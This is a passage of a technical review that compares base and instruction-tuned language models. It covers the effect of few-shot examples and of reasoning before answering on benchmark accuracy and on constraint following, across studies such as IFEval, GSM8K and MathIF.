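They scored each mixture on 21 standard language tasks, such as answering questions about a passage, classifying the sentiment of financial news and answering multiple-choice exam questions. Each prompt included 1 to 20 solved examples. They also measured each mixture's win rate on AlpacaEval. The last column shows the change in that win rate, in points, from the fully tuned model to the mixture that did best on the 21 tasks.

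| Model | Base | Fully tuned | Best mixture | Change in AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 64.8 | 60.9 | 65.9 (λ = 2/8) | −16.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.4 | 58.3 | 61.9 (λ = 4/8) | −15.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.3 | 61.2 | 62.4 (λ = 5/8) | −5.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.0 | 70.0 | 71.4 (λ = 5/8) | −0.9 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 67.4 | 65.1 | 67.4 (λ = 0) | not measured |

The fully tuned model beat its base version in nine of the 18 pairs and lost to it in the other nine. The best value of λ was below 1 for all 18 pairs, and in 17 of them a mixture beat both models, usually by a point or two.

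The results don't establish that full tuning always damages a model's ability to learn from examples. Mixing also helped in pairs where the tuned version was already better than the base, so averaging two related models may be useful in itself. The researchers chose the best of nine mixtures using the same tasks on which they report its score, which slightly inflates that score. This inflation can't explain why λ = 1 never won in 18 pairs, but it makes gains of half a point hard to interpret.

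The loss in instruction-following is often smaller than in the table, because a developer doesn't have to choose the mixture that does best on the 21 tasks. With λ at 5/8, Llama 3 70B scored 4.9% higher on those tasks than the fully tuned model, while its AlpacaEval win rate fell by no more than 1% (both figures are relative). A developer who depends on word limits or valid JSON would have to test those separately.

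### Do the two studies disagree?

The two studies agree fairly well when the prompt includes solved examples. Tuned models outperformed their base models in half the pairs in each study, four of eight on GSM8K and nine of 18 on the 21 tasks. İrsoy and colleagues have no zero-shot results, so they neither confirm nor contradict the 33-point loss.

The losses they did find may have a different cause from those on GSM8K. Tuned models tend to write conversational answers, and some of the 21 tasks reward brevity. Several score an answer by its word overlap with a reference answer, so if the reference is "Paris", then "Paris" scores 1 and "It is Paris" scores only 0.5. On multiple-choice tasks, the program reads the probabilities of the options, so chattiness matters less. But the prompts suit a base model, because they are plain text, with "Question:" and "Answer:" on separate lines, without the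 special markers that separate the user's turn from the model's in a chat.

GSM8K requires multi-step reasoning, and the model passes if any of 20 attempts is correct, so a base model can ramble in most of them and still pass. Rambling would lower its score on a task that judges the exact words of a single answer. A tuned model could therefore score worse in the GSM8K study because its attempts vary too little, and in the other study because it adds unrequested words.

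*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) provides some zero-shot evidence. It compared five tuned models with their base versions on 94 tasks about US population statistics, such as how likely a person of a given age and income is to have diabetes. For both versions, a program read the probabilities that the model gave to the labels of the possible answers, so neither had to write anything in a particular format.

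In all five pairs, the tuned version did as well as the base or better overall. Tuning raised scores from zero on a number of tasks and, mostly for DeepSeek and Gemma 3, lowered them on a few. Plečko and colleagues conclude more cautiously that tuning doesn't substantially change performance. All the models did poorly, and any result no better than a simple guess counts as zero, which could hide some losses. The tasks also test knowledge of population statistics, which is a different skill from multi-step arithmetic. Even so, these results are evidence against the idea that tuned models are generally worse when the prompt has no examples.

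### The alignment tax

Researchers have worried about losses like these since InstructGPT, when Ouyang and colleagues named them the alignment tax. To counter them, they mixed text prediction back into the training. Partial adaptation is similar, but it moves the model back towards its base version after training. Fleshman and Van Durme, who proposed it in 2024, suspected that tuning makes a model lose some of the knowledge it gained from predicting text.

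The tax may have shrunk since then. In the comparison by İrsoy and colleagues, the tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 all scored lower than their base models, while those of Llama 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 all scored higher. Tuning lowered Mistral 7B's score by 3.3 points in version 0.1 but raised it by 1.8 in version 0.3. Developers may have become better at tuning. İrsoy and colleagues point out that Meta averaged several saved versions of Llama 3.3 during its training, which may already have provided some of the benefit of mixing.

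These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the trend covers few families, so it would be risky to assume that the tax has disappeared in current models. The word "tax" is also a little misleading because it suggests one fixed loss. In the tests by Munjal and colleagues, even without the suspect MedCalc rows, tuned models' overall scores ranged from 38 points below their base versions' to 38 points above. Kimi K2 had the 38-point loss on MedCalc when the prompt asked for a direct answer, but it lost only 6 points when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

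### What would settle the matter?

The most useful experiment would repeat the zero-shot GSM8K test and change one thing at a time. If the tuned Llama3-70B rises from 58% to about 97% when it no longer has to answer in JSON, the format caused the loss. If it stays near 58%, researchers could test the tuned and base models with the same branching method, then with the same ordinary sampling, and report results for both one attempt and 20. A loss that remained with one attempt, the same sampling and free-form answers would come from the tuning itself. It would also help to read a sample of the failed answers, since both automatic graders made errors.

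For MedCalc, the test would need the corrected answer key, now available as MedCalc-Bench Verified, and a comparison with a program that guesses 20 times. For İrsoy and colleagues' 21 tasks, it would need one version without examples and another in the chat format each tuned model was trained on.

Even with examples in the prompt, comparing the base and tuned models is not entirely fair. As *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) points out, a base model learns the task from a few examples, while a tuned model may have trained on large amounts of similar data. The result could show which version is more useful for a task, but not which one reasons better.

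Outsiders can run these experiments only on open models, because the experiments require the base version. Customers can compare a closed model such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 with other products or its own earlier versions, but they can't check what tuning added or took away.

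## Do examples in the prompt still help?

Instruction-tuned models can work from the request alone, but many developers add solved examples anyway. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual advice that performance typically improves with up to four to eight examples and then levels off. Recent tests of tuned models show much less consistent results. Four examples raised a small model's accuracy on sarcastic tweets by 12 points, while two examples lowered a much larger model's score at sorting news stories by 27 points.

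### What an example can contribute

Suppose a company wants a model to sort customers' emails into "urgent" and "routine", and puts three labeled emails in the prompt. The examples show the output format, such as a single lowercase word. They can also show what the labels mean to this company, such as whether a late parcel is urgent. If the task is unfamiliar, they may teach the model how to do it.

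Correct labels in the examples seem to matter less than one might expect. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the labels with random ones, and this barely lowered the scores of 12 models on classification and multiple-choice tasks. The examples helped mainly by showing which labels existed, what kind of text to expect and how to format the answer. Random labels probably work only if the model already has a fair idea of what the labels mean, so it can't learn a company's private definition of "urgent" from them.

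Some gains do seem to come from the model learning from the examples. *Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?* (2025) tested models on images from materials science. GPT-4o's accuracy on one difficult part of the test rose from 52% with no examples to 74% with 16. But Qwen2.5-VL-32B did notably worse with examples than without.

Examples can mislead a model in the same ways they help it. It may copy an accidental feature of the format, such as the length of the sample answers. If all three sample emails are urgent, it may call the next one urgent too. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tests this with examples whose answers are all the same or run 1, 2, 3, followed by a question whose correct answer breaks the pattern. OLMo 3 7B scored near 0% on a letter-counting version throughout training because it tended to continue the pattern instead of counting. The 32-billion-parameter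 version did the real task more often, though it could suddenly go back to copying. These were base models still in training, so tuned models may be less prone to this.

### Worked solutions in mathematics

Examples in math prompts usually include the reasoning as well as the answer. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether these worked solutions still help tuned models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on the harder MATH. Every prompt also told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box, using a typesetting command.

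Examples clearly improved reasoning only in weak or old models, such as Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 2 7B. The first results seemed to favor examples because common grading programs took the last number in the reply as the answer and misjudged many boxed answers. Once the researchers made the grader read the box, the zero-shot GSM8K scores rose above the few-shot ones. They then used the corrected grader in every setting and tried seven ways of choosing eight examples. For strong models, such as the larger Qwen2.5 versions, the few-shot scores were mostly equal to or below the zero-shot score.

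Cheng and colleagues replaced half the words in the examples with "XXX", shuffled them, or blanked out everything, but the stronger models usually remained about as accurate. They conclude that these models tend to ignore the examples.

It is probably too strong to say that models ignore the examples, since examples can change which problems a model gets right even when its accuracy stays about the same. Llama 3.1 8B made 183 errors on GSM8K without examples and 182 with eight, but it got only 91 problems wrong in both settings. Adding the examples therefore fixed 92 answers and broke 91 others, which together make up 14% of the test.

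*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that examples lower the scores of "reasoning-specialized" models. The models date from 2024 and have seven or eight billion parameters, so the term does not refer to the reasoning modes of current products. Mistral trained Mathstral for mathematics, Qwen2.5 7B is a general model that is good at mathematics, and Llama 3.1 8B served as the non-specialized comparison. The table gives GSM8K accuracy, with the best result from 1 to 16 examples in the last two rows.

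| Prompt | Mathstral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 83.8 | 88.6 | 67.3 |
| Problem and "Let's think step by step" | 86.1 | 90.9 | 81.4 |
| Worked solutions from the dataset | 74.2 | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| The model's own correct solutions | 83.6 | 89.6 | 77.7 |

Only Mathstral shows a large loss, of almost ten points. Qwen's best result with dataset examples is 83.4% in the paper's text but 87.6% in its table. Using the table's figure reduces Qwen's loss from five points to one.

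Mathstral lost almost nothing when the examples were solutions it had written itself, so the presence of examples alone wasn't the problem. Pushkin and colleagues think that imitating somebody else's style and format distracts the model from the mathematics. Llama, which sometimes states an answer first and justifies it afterwards, gained 13 points from the dataset's examples, but it gained 14 from the sentence "Let's think step by step". Cheng and colleagues included a similar sentence in all their prompts, which may be why examples added so little to their zero-shot scores.

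### Sorting text into categories

Examples did better in *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026), a study of text classification. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 and the much smaller Qwen3-8B four examples for each of five tasks, and asked them either to answer directly or to reason step by step first. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, compared with no examples.

| Task | GPT-5.2, direct | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Qwen3-8B, direct | Qwen3-8B, reasoning |
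|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news story | +0.8 | +1.7 | +7.5 | +0.9 |
| Type of question | +0.6 | +1.0 | −3.0 | +8.1 |
| Positive or negative review | +1.5 | +1.0 | +1.7 | +2.1 |
| Irony in tweets | +1.4 | +3.6 | +12.6 | +11.7 |
| Sarcasm in tweets | +1.1 | +3.1 | +11.9 | +13.6 |

GPT-5.2 gained in all ten comparisons, though some gains are tiny. On the question-type test, 0.6 points is three questions out of 500.

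Examples seem to have helped Qwen on sarcasm by clarifying what the label meant. Answering directly without examples, it classified only 32% of the tweets correctly, while random guessing would get about 50%. A model that simply couldn't detect sarcasm should do no worse than chance, so Qwen was probably using "sarcastic" quite differently from the dataset, in which people labeled their own tweets. Even with four examples, it reached only 44%.

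The one loss may come from the choice of examples. The question-type task has six labels, so four examples leave out at least two, and Qwen may have favored the labels in the examples. Guo and colleagues similarly suggest that it overfitted to the examples. With reasoning, though, Qwen gained eight points on the same task, so reasoning may have prevented this bias.

Results on the news task look very different in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026), which varied the number of examples. These are F1 scores, on a 0–100 scale, for four of the paper's five models on 200 stories.

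| Model | No examples | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 88.6 | 89.6 | 92.2 | 89.8 | 91.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.5 | 86.5 | 86.6 | 83.5 | 55.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.7 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 74.6 | 69.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.7 | 75.7 | 63.5 | 78.5 | 78.1 |

Missing labels may also explain part of this. One or two examples can't cover all four topics, and Llama 3.3 70B did worst with two examples and partly recovered with five. But Gemini and Llama 3.1 8B did best with two, so missing labels can't be the whole explanation. Each column also comes from one fixed set of examples, and an unlucky set could produce a dip by itself.

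I would not take Llama 3.1 8B's 34-point jump from a single example at face value. Guo and colleagues got an F1 score of 80.9 from the same model on the same news dataset with no examples, so the starting score of 52.5 was probably low because of the prompt or the grading. Dwivedi and Soni had already found that a grader missed labels inside wordier replies. Fixing this raised the 70B model's scores by as much as a factor of three, and the table shows that model's corrected scores.

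### A penalty shootout

*Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) found losses on a task that only requires counting. The model reads a commentary on a penalty shootout with five shots per side and names the winner. In some versions, a miss scores the point or the lowest total wins.

Adding three correctly solved examples to the prompt lowered the average accuracy of 14 models from 94.6% to 81.8%. Accuracy fell almost as much under the ordinary rules, from 96.4% to 84.6%, so the odd rules weren't the main cause. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 100% without examples and 88% to 98% with them, depending on the rules. Gemma 2 27B fell from 48% to 7% in the version where misses score. Qwen2.5 72B's accuracy hardly changed.

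Part of this drop comes from how the researchers chose the questions. They drew all four questions in each few-shot prompt, including the one the model had to answer, from the half that had been harder for models without examples. If every zero-shot error fell in that half, zero-shot accuracy on it would have averaged about 89%. The harder questions could then explain five of the 13 points, but probably not the rest. They also don't explain DeepSeek-R1's drop well, because none of its questions had been hard for it.

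Albright and colleagues don't know the cause but suggest that the models were unfamiliar with this style of prompt. Another possibility is that the examples discouraged counting. The question includes an instruction to reason before answering. If the sample answers gave only the winner, a model that copied them would have skipped the reasoning it needed.

### Which tasks and models benefit?

Whether examples help depends partly on how well the model does without them. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025) asked 28 older models yes-or-no questions about rules with exceptions, such as whether "birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird" make it reasonable to infer that Tweety flies. All ten models that scored below 60% without examples improved with them, and Llama 2 7B improved the most, by 29 points. Of the 18 that scored above 78% without examples,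 twelve improved and six got worse. Claude 3 Opus had the highest score without examples, 96.5%, and lost seven points with them.

Some of that pattern arises because a model that already scores 96.5% can't gain more than 3.5 points. A model's score on the task is also a better guide to how much examples will help than its general strength. One version of GPT-4o, a strong model for its time, started at 78% and gained 16 points, perhaps because the examples clarified what the researchers meant by a reasonable inference.

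The type of task matters because some requests leave out information that examples can supply. "Is this tweet sarcastic?" leaves out the dataset's criteria for sarcasm, and examples raised even GPT-5.2's score on that task by about three points when it reasoned. A word problem or a shootout with written rules already includes the information the model needs. Examples can still show a weak model how to solve it, but they mostly distract a strong one.

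Worked reasoning in the examples can replace the model's own method, which helps or hurts depending on which method is better. The mathematics results for Llama 2 7B and Mathstral are consistent with this. Examples without worked reasoning can also hurt, since Llama 3.3 70B lost 27 points on news topics with examples that contained only labels.

These three factors account for most of the results, but no study here varied them one at a time. The newest model in the comparisons is GPT-5.2, which is a year old, so the size of the effects in current models is uncertain.

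### When the examples contradict the instruction

Suppose a prompt asks for summaries of at most 20 words and then shows four sample summaries of 60 words each. The model can obey the instruction or imitate the samples. Camassa and Shiller tested such conflicts in 2026 and, according to *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026), found that models can stop following the instruction and start following the pattern after repeated contradictory examples. They also found that standard capability benchmarks are poor predictors of which models are susceptible.

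A single example can also change how a model interprets a rule. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* describes a test in which the prompt gives a word a new meaning and then uses it in one sentence. For instance, a prompt might state that "red" now means "large" and continue with "She painted the door red", which conflicts with the new meaning. The model's interpretation of the rule depends on how well the sentence fits it. A developer could accidentally create a conflict between a rule and an example by changing the rule at the top of a long prompt and forgetting an old sample reply further down.

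The mathematics experiments also show how much examples and written instructions each affect a model's output. The worked solutions in GSM8K end with four hash signs and the answer. After one such example, with no written instruction about format, Qwen2.5 7B failed to give a readable answer in that form 96.5% of the time. After 16 examples, it still failed 4.6% of the time. When Pushkin and colleagues added a written format instruction to the single example, the failure rate was 0.7%, so one instruction worked better than 15 more examples. However, adding the instruction also lowered accuracy from 86.9% to 83.4%, judged on the answers alone, whatever their format.

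Cheng and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. In their prompts, the written instruction was to box the answer, but the standard examples ended with "So the answer is". Scores from the uncorrected grader, which misjudged boxed answers, were higher when the prompt had examples. This suggests that the models often copied the examples' ending, either in addition to the box or instead of it.

Examples that agree with the instruction don't guarantee that a model will follow it either. Lim and Lim added three such examples to their test that requires the model to reply with only an option's label. Fifteen of the 20 models improved, but the overall gain was not statistically significant.

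### Scores with and without examples

Examples can look essential or slightly harmful depending on how the same answers are scored. When a program accepted only answers after the hash signs, Qwen2.5 7B's GSM8K score rose from 3.0% with one example to 81.1% with 16. When the model was asked to restate its final answers as numbers, the score for the same solutions fell from 86.9% with one example to 84.5% with 16. The extra examples taught the model the answer format but did not improve its mathematics.

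A headline score measured with examples can also understate what a model can do. Mistral reported 77.1% for Mathstral on GSM8K using worked examples, but a user who types in only the problem can expect about 84%. Pushkin and colleagues point out that a weak few-shot baseline exaggerates the gain from any new method that researchers compare with it.

A weak zero-shot baseline can also exaggerate how much a method helps. *LogicDiff* (2026) presents a method for improving a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words in stages instead of writing from left to right. Without examples, the method raised the model's GSM8K score from 22.0% to 60.7%. With eight examples, the model scored 70.0% with or without the method. The few-shot runs also allowed answers twice as long, so the examples may not account for all of the baseline's rise from 22.0% to 70.0%.

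The same caution applies to the instruction-following scores that vendors quote. IFEval uses only zero-shot prompts, so a model could score 95% on it and still exceed a customer's written length limit by copying the length of five longer sample replies in the prompt.

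## Does reasoning before answering make a model more obedient?

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *When Thinking Fails* that reasoning before answering usually made models follow constraints less well. This is surprising because reasoning lets a model draft, count and check before it answers, which ought to help with a word limit or a list of forbidden words. The researchers ran each model on IFEval twice, once with the plain prompt and once with an instruction to think step by step about the constraints, writing the thinking after "THINK:" and the answer after "ANSWER:".

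In the paper's main table, 12 of 13 models met fewer constraints when they reasoned before answering. (The abstract gives the number of models as 15, and the results section gives it as 14.) The average loss was 5.6 points, and Llama 3 8B had the largest, falling from 75.2% to 59.0%. Only Mixtral 8x7B improved, by 3.4 points. Every model also scored lower when it reasoned first on ComplexBench, a set of 1,150 instructions whose requirements often depend on one another, though most of those losses were smaller.

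Built-in reasoning lowered scores less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% on IFEval without its thinking mode and 90.2% with it. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 1.9 points below DeepSeek-V3, but R1 also had extra training, which may account for some or all of the gap.

Some of the losses may be grading errors. In one of the paper's examples, the model was asked for an Italian haiku without commas. The haiku it wrote after reasoning has none, but it failed because the reasoning contained commas. Li and colleagues say they graded only the answers, so this may be an isolated slip, but they don't report how many other failures were like it. Other failures they describe are real, such as answers that ran over a word limit, added an English translation where only a foreign language was allowed, or continued after a required closing phrase.

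### Planning improves and precision gets worse

Telling a model to think step by step changes the prompt as well as the reasoning. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, avoided this by using open models whose thinking can be switched on or off. The weights and the written request stayed the same, and the grader saw only the final answer. The study covered nine models, five from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and four from Tencent's Hunyuan family. The table gives strict prompt-level IFEval scores for some of them.

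| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Prompts that changed between pass and fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.5% | 59.0% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.5% | 76.0% | 10.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.2% | 73.9% | 11.5% |
| Hunyuan-4B | 61.4% | 64.7% | 21.6% |
| Hunyuan-7B | 63.4% | 63.4% | 23.5% |

Thinking before answering lowered the total score of every Qwen3 model and raised it for three of the four Hunyuan models. Most of the changes on individual prompts cancelled out in these totals. Qwen3-14B passed only three fewer of the 541 prompts with thinking on, but about 55 results changed, with 26 going from fail to pass and 29 from pass to fail.

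Senthil Kumar sorted IFEval's 25 constraint types into three groups according to how they changed in Qwen3:

| Group | Constraints | Effect of thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Planning (5 types) | Word counts, how often a letter appears, numbers of placeholders or highlighted sections, a set first word in a given paragraph | Mostly better |
| Precision (9 types) | No commas, all capitals, all lowercase, quotation marks around the answer, an exact closing phrase, a postscript, repeating the prompt, two separate answers, a required language | Worse |
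| Neutral (11 types) | JSON, titles, bullet counts, keywords and others | No stable direction |

Qwen3's results can't confirm this split, because they were used to define the groups. Hunyuan is the fairer test, since Senthil Kumar fixed the groups before looking at its results. In all four Hunyuan models, planning improved (by 10.6 to 20.1 points) and precision got worse (by 5.3 to 9.6 points). Two model families is still a small sample, and another researcher might draw the groups differently.

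Li and colleagues, who read individual answers, only partly agree with Senthil Kumar. Like Senthil Kumar, they found that reasoning led models to break rules on commas, capitals and language. But they report that reasoning helps models put quotation marks around the answer and makes them worse at keeping to word limits, and Senthil Kumar found the reverse. In one of their examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to end a cover letter with an exact phrase and phone number. It failed without reasoning because it added a full stop, which it left out when it reasoned. I would give more weight to Senthil Kumar on which constraints improve, because those results are counts over the whole test, while Li and colleagues don't say how common each of their patterns was.

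### The same score with different failures

Suppose a shop generates 200 product descriptions a day. Half the requests set a word count range, and the other half forbid commas because the shop's software stores the text in a comma-separated file.

| Requests that pass | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Word count | 70 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| No commas | 90 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Total | 160 of 200 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |

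The score is 80% either way, but turning thinking on doubles the number of descriptions that break the file, from 10 to 20. If the shop turned thinking on only for the word-count requests, 170 of the 200 descriptions would pass, or 85%. The real Hunyuan-7B showed a similar pattern. Its total score stayed the same, while its score rose 10.6 points on planning constraints and fell 9.2 points on precision constraints.

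### Longer answers account for most of the precision loss

A longer answer gives a model more chances to break an instruction. If a model told to avoid commas has a 1% chance of using one in each sentence, a 10-sentence answer will comply 90% of the time and a 20-sentence answer only 82%. So thinking might hurt precision simply by making the final answer longer.

Across all pairs of Qwen3 answers, one with thinking and one without, thinking lowered the pass rate on precision constraints by 8.5 points. To test whether differences in length explained this loss, Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of similar length. The loss was 1.6 points when the lengths were within 30% of each other and 2.3 points when they were within 10%. Differences in length therefore account for roughly three quarters of the precision loss. In the pairs of similar length, thinking still raised the pass rate on planning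 constraints by about four points.

The typical answer hardly changed in length, though. For four of the five Qwen3 models, the median change was a decrease of 2 to 9 words. The average rose by 11 to 67 words because thinking made some answers much longer, and this minority may cause much of the damage.

Matching answers by length also removes some real failures. If a user asks a model to repeat the prompt and it doesn't, that failure makes its answer shorter, and the pair drops out of the comparison because the two lengths differ. The true loss unrelated to length could therefore be larger than two points.

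### Do models lose sight of the constraint?

Li and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on attention. When a language model chooses the next piece of text, it gives every earlier piece a weight that determines how much that piece influences the choice. The weights add up to 1. The researchers marked the pieces of the prompt that stated constraints and calculated their average weight while the model wrote its answer:

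constraint attention = total weight on the constraint pieces / number of constraint pieces

Constraint attention, averaged over the model's layers, was usually lower when the model reasoned before answering than when it didn't. The drop was larger in cases where reasoning had made the answer worse.

Part of the fall in attention to the constraint would happen even if the model didn't neglect it in particular, because reasoning adds text that also receives attention. If a model spreads its attention evenly over a 100-piece prompt, each piece gets a weight of 0.01. After 300 pieces of reasoning, each gets 0.0025. This doesn't easily explain why the fall was larger in the failures, because the length of the reasoning was almost unrelated to whether it helped or hurt. However, the published measurements come from models with only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

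Senthil Kumar's results suggest that forgetting does not explain every failure. A separate program scored how closely the thinking text related to each constraint. For planning constraints, this score barely predicted success (a correlation of about 0.02). The average score was highest in the 39 cases where thinking turned a pass into a failure. These models seem to have discussed the constraint in their thinking and then failed to carry it out.

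In another experiment, Senthil Kumar took constraints that a model met in one mode and failed in the other, copied internal values from the successful run into the failing run, and had the model answer again. The values were taken just after the model read the prompt. For 52% of the precision failures but only 31% of the planning failures, at least one such copy repaired the failure. This fits the idea that the benefit for planning comes from the written thinking, which the copied values don't contain.

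### Constraints inside mathematics problems

IFEval's tasks need little reasoning, so they may be a poor test of whether reasoning helps. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MathIF, a test of 420 mathematics problems ranging from school word problems to competition questions. Each problem has one to three constraints that a program can check, such as answering in under 500 words, in Chinese, or with exactly three bullet points.

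Qwen3-14B, the best of the 23 open reasoning models, met all the constraints on 50.7% of the math problems. Adding constraints also lowered accuracy, from 71.4% to 64.3% for Qwen3-14B and from 52.9% to 31.7% for a small DeepSeek-R1 derivative.

Fu and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability trades off against obedience. The comparison between models doesn't support this very well, since the models that solved more problems also tended to meet more constraints. The training experiments are better evidence. Training Qwen2.5-7B to imitate long solutions, and then rewarding it for correct answers, raised its average mathematics score from 13.6% to 32.8% but lowered the share of MathIF problems on which it met every constraint from 16.0% to 7.6%. However, the training didn't reward meeting constraints, so rewarding both correct answers and meeting constraints might avoid the loss.

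The researchers also made a 1.5-billion-parameter model reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" each time it was about to stop. The more often they did this, the fewer constraints it met. They suspected that long reasoning puts too much text between the constraint and the answer, so they repeated the constraint at the end of the reasoning. Qwen3-32B then met all the constraints on 59.3% of problems, up from 43.8%, but its share of correct answers fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. In Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, the same change raised the share of constraints met by less than one point and cut correct answers from 51.9% to 30.0%. The distance between the constraint and the answer may therefore matter for some models but hardly at all for others.

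### Choosing when to reason

Li and colleagues tried four remedies for the losses they found. One was to put corrected examples with reasoning in the prompt, which helped some models but lowered Llama 3 8B from 59.0% to 36.8%. The table shows the other three. In self-reflection, the model checks its first answer against the constraints and revises it if necessary. In another, the model reads the instruction and decides whether to reason. In the last, that decision is made by a separate classifier, trained for each model on cases where reasoning had or had not helped.

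| IFEval score (%) | No reasoning | Always reasons | Self-reflection | Model decides | Classifier decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 | 92.1 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 88.3 | 85.3 | 84.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 65.1 | 59.0 | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6 | 57.7 | 74.3 | 59.7 | 68.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.0 | 56.4 | 55.6 | 33.1 | 55.1 |

Li and colleagues recommend the classifier as the most consistent remedy. It recovered much of the lost performance, but ten of the 13 models still scored higher on IFEval without the instruction to reason step by step. The classifiers were trained on half of the benchmark and tested on the other half, which has the same kinds of constraint, so they might choose less well on a customer's own requests.

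Letting the model decide whether to reason did little on IFEval because models chose to reason too often. Llama 3 8B scored exactly the same as when it always reasoned. Mixtral scored 33.1%, far below its scores both with and without reasoning, which looks more like a formatting fault or an error than a run of bad choices. The method worked better on ComplexBench, where it improved every model's score.

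Seven of the 13 models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, scored higher on IFEval with self-reflection than with no reasoning. But self-reflection needs a second run for every request, and on ComplexBench most models scored lower with it than when they reasoned once.

None of these methods selects a mode based on the type of constraint. A developer whose requests always have the same constraints could do this manually by running a sample in both modes and keeping the better mode for each kind of request.

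### Which setting produced the published score?

Published scores for leading models often come from a high reasoning setting. Ai2's published IFBench scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 used extra-high effort. Vals AI also ran GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort (*GPT 5.5*), and each test on its own index cost an average of $4.81 and took an average of nearly 18 minutes. One exception is Grok 4.3, which led the later IFBench table from Artificial Analysis at medium effort.

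Models can follow instructions far less well with less reasoning. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, gave models programming tasks with 12 style instructions, many of them contradictory, and a priority for each. GPT-5.4 passed 15.5% of the tasks with no reasoning and 60.9% at high effort. The model has to work out which instruction takes priority, so reasoning probably helps more on this test than it would with a simple word limit. On *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), which tests how well agents follow instructions in very long inputs, changing the effort level moved a model's score by at most about three points.

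Scores don't always rise steadily with effort either. The two Claude models that Zhang and colleagues tested did worse at low effort than with thinking off, then recovered at medium and high. With thinking off, they worked through the conflicts in the visible answer, but they stopped doing so at low effort. Turning thinking off may therefore shorten the output less than a buyer expects. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, and found visible reasoning in 62% of answers to open-ended mathematics problems even when the prompt said to answer directly without reasoning. Such an answer breaks the instruction if the user asked for only a number.

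The most expensive effort setting isn't a safe choice for every request. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 89 tasks that an agent carries out in a terminal. When they raised the effort from high to extra-high, the model solved five tasks it had failed before and failed eight it had solved. With one run per task, some of those changes are luck, and the tasks don't test constraints like IFEval's. But on tasks that a model could solve at every setting, the highest effort cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

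A buyer who runs a model at low effort therefore can't estimate its score by subtracting a few points from the published one. The difference between settings was 45 points for GPT-5.4 on conflicting instructions, while every Qwen3 model scored slightly higher on IFEval with thinking off. Even if two settings had the same total score, they might fail on different instructions, such as word counts at low effort and commas at high effort.

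## What happens with many instructions, system prompts and long conversations?

An IFEval prompt has at most three constraints, and the model gets them all in one message. A deployed assistant may have forty rules in its system prompt, and the user may add requirements halfway through the conversation. A coding agent may also load rule files that somebody else wrote. A high score on short prompts is weak evidence of how well such a product follows instructions, partly because small failure rates add up across many rules.

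### Twenty rules at 98% each

If a model follows each instruction 98% of the time and its failures are independent, it follows all n instructions with probability 0.98ⁿ. For 20 instructions that is about 67%, so about a third of its answers violate at least one instruction.

Some rules fail much more often than 2% of the time. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's success rates on single instructions were 98% for including keywords, 88% for bullet points, 87% for a paragraph count and 73% for a sentence count. By the same arithmetic, GPT-4o would follow all four in one prompt about 55% of the time.

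Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tested longer lists by having each model write a short essay under 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always present: a word-count range, a number of paragraphs, a first word, a closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. Every other rule required or banned a particular word. The table shows how often two models from 2026 followed every rule, with 160 essays per cell.

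| Rules | Arithmetic at 98% per rule | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 93.8% | 91.9% |
| 20 | 67% | 75.0% | 82.5% |
| 40 | 45% | 23.8% | 31.2% |
| 80 | 20% | 0% | 1.9% |

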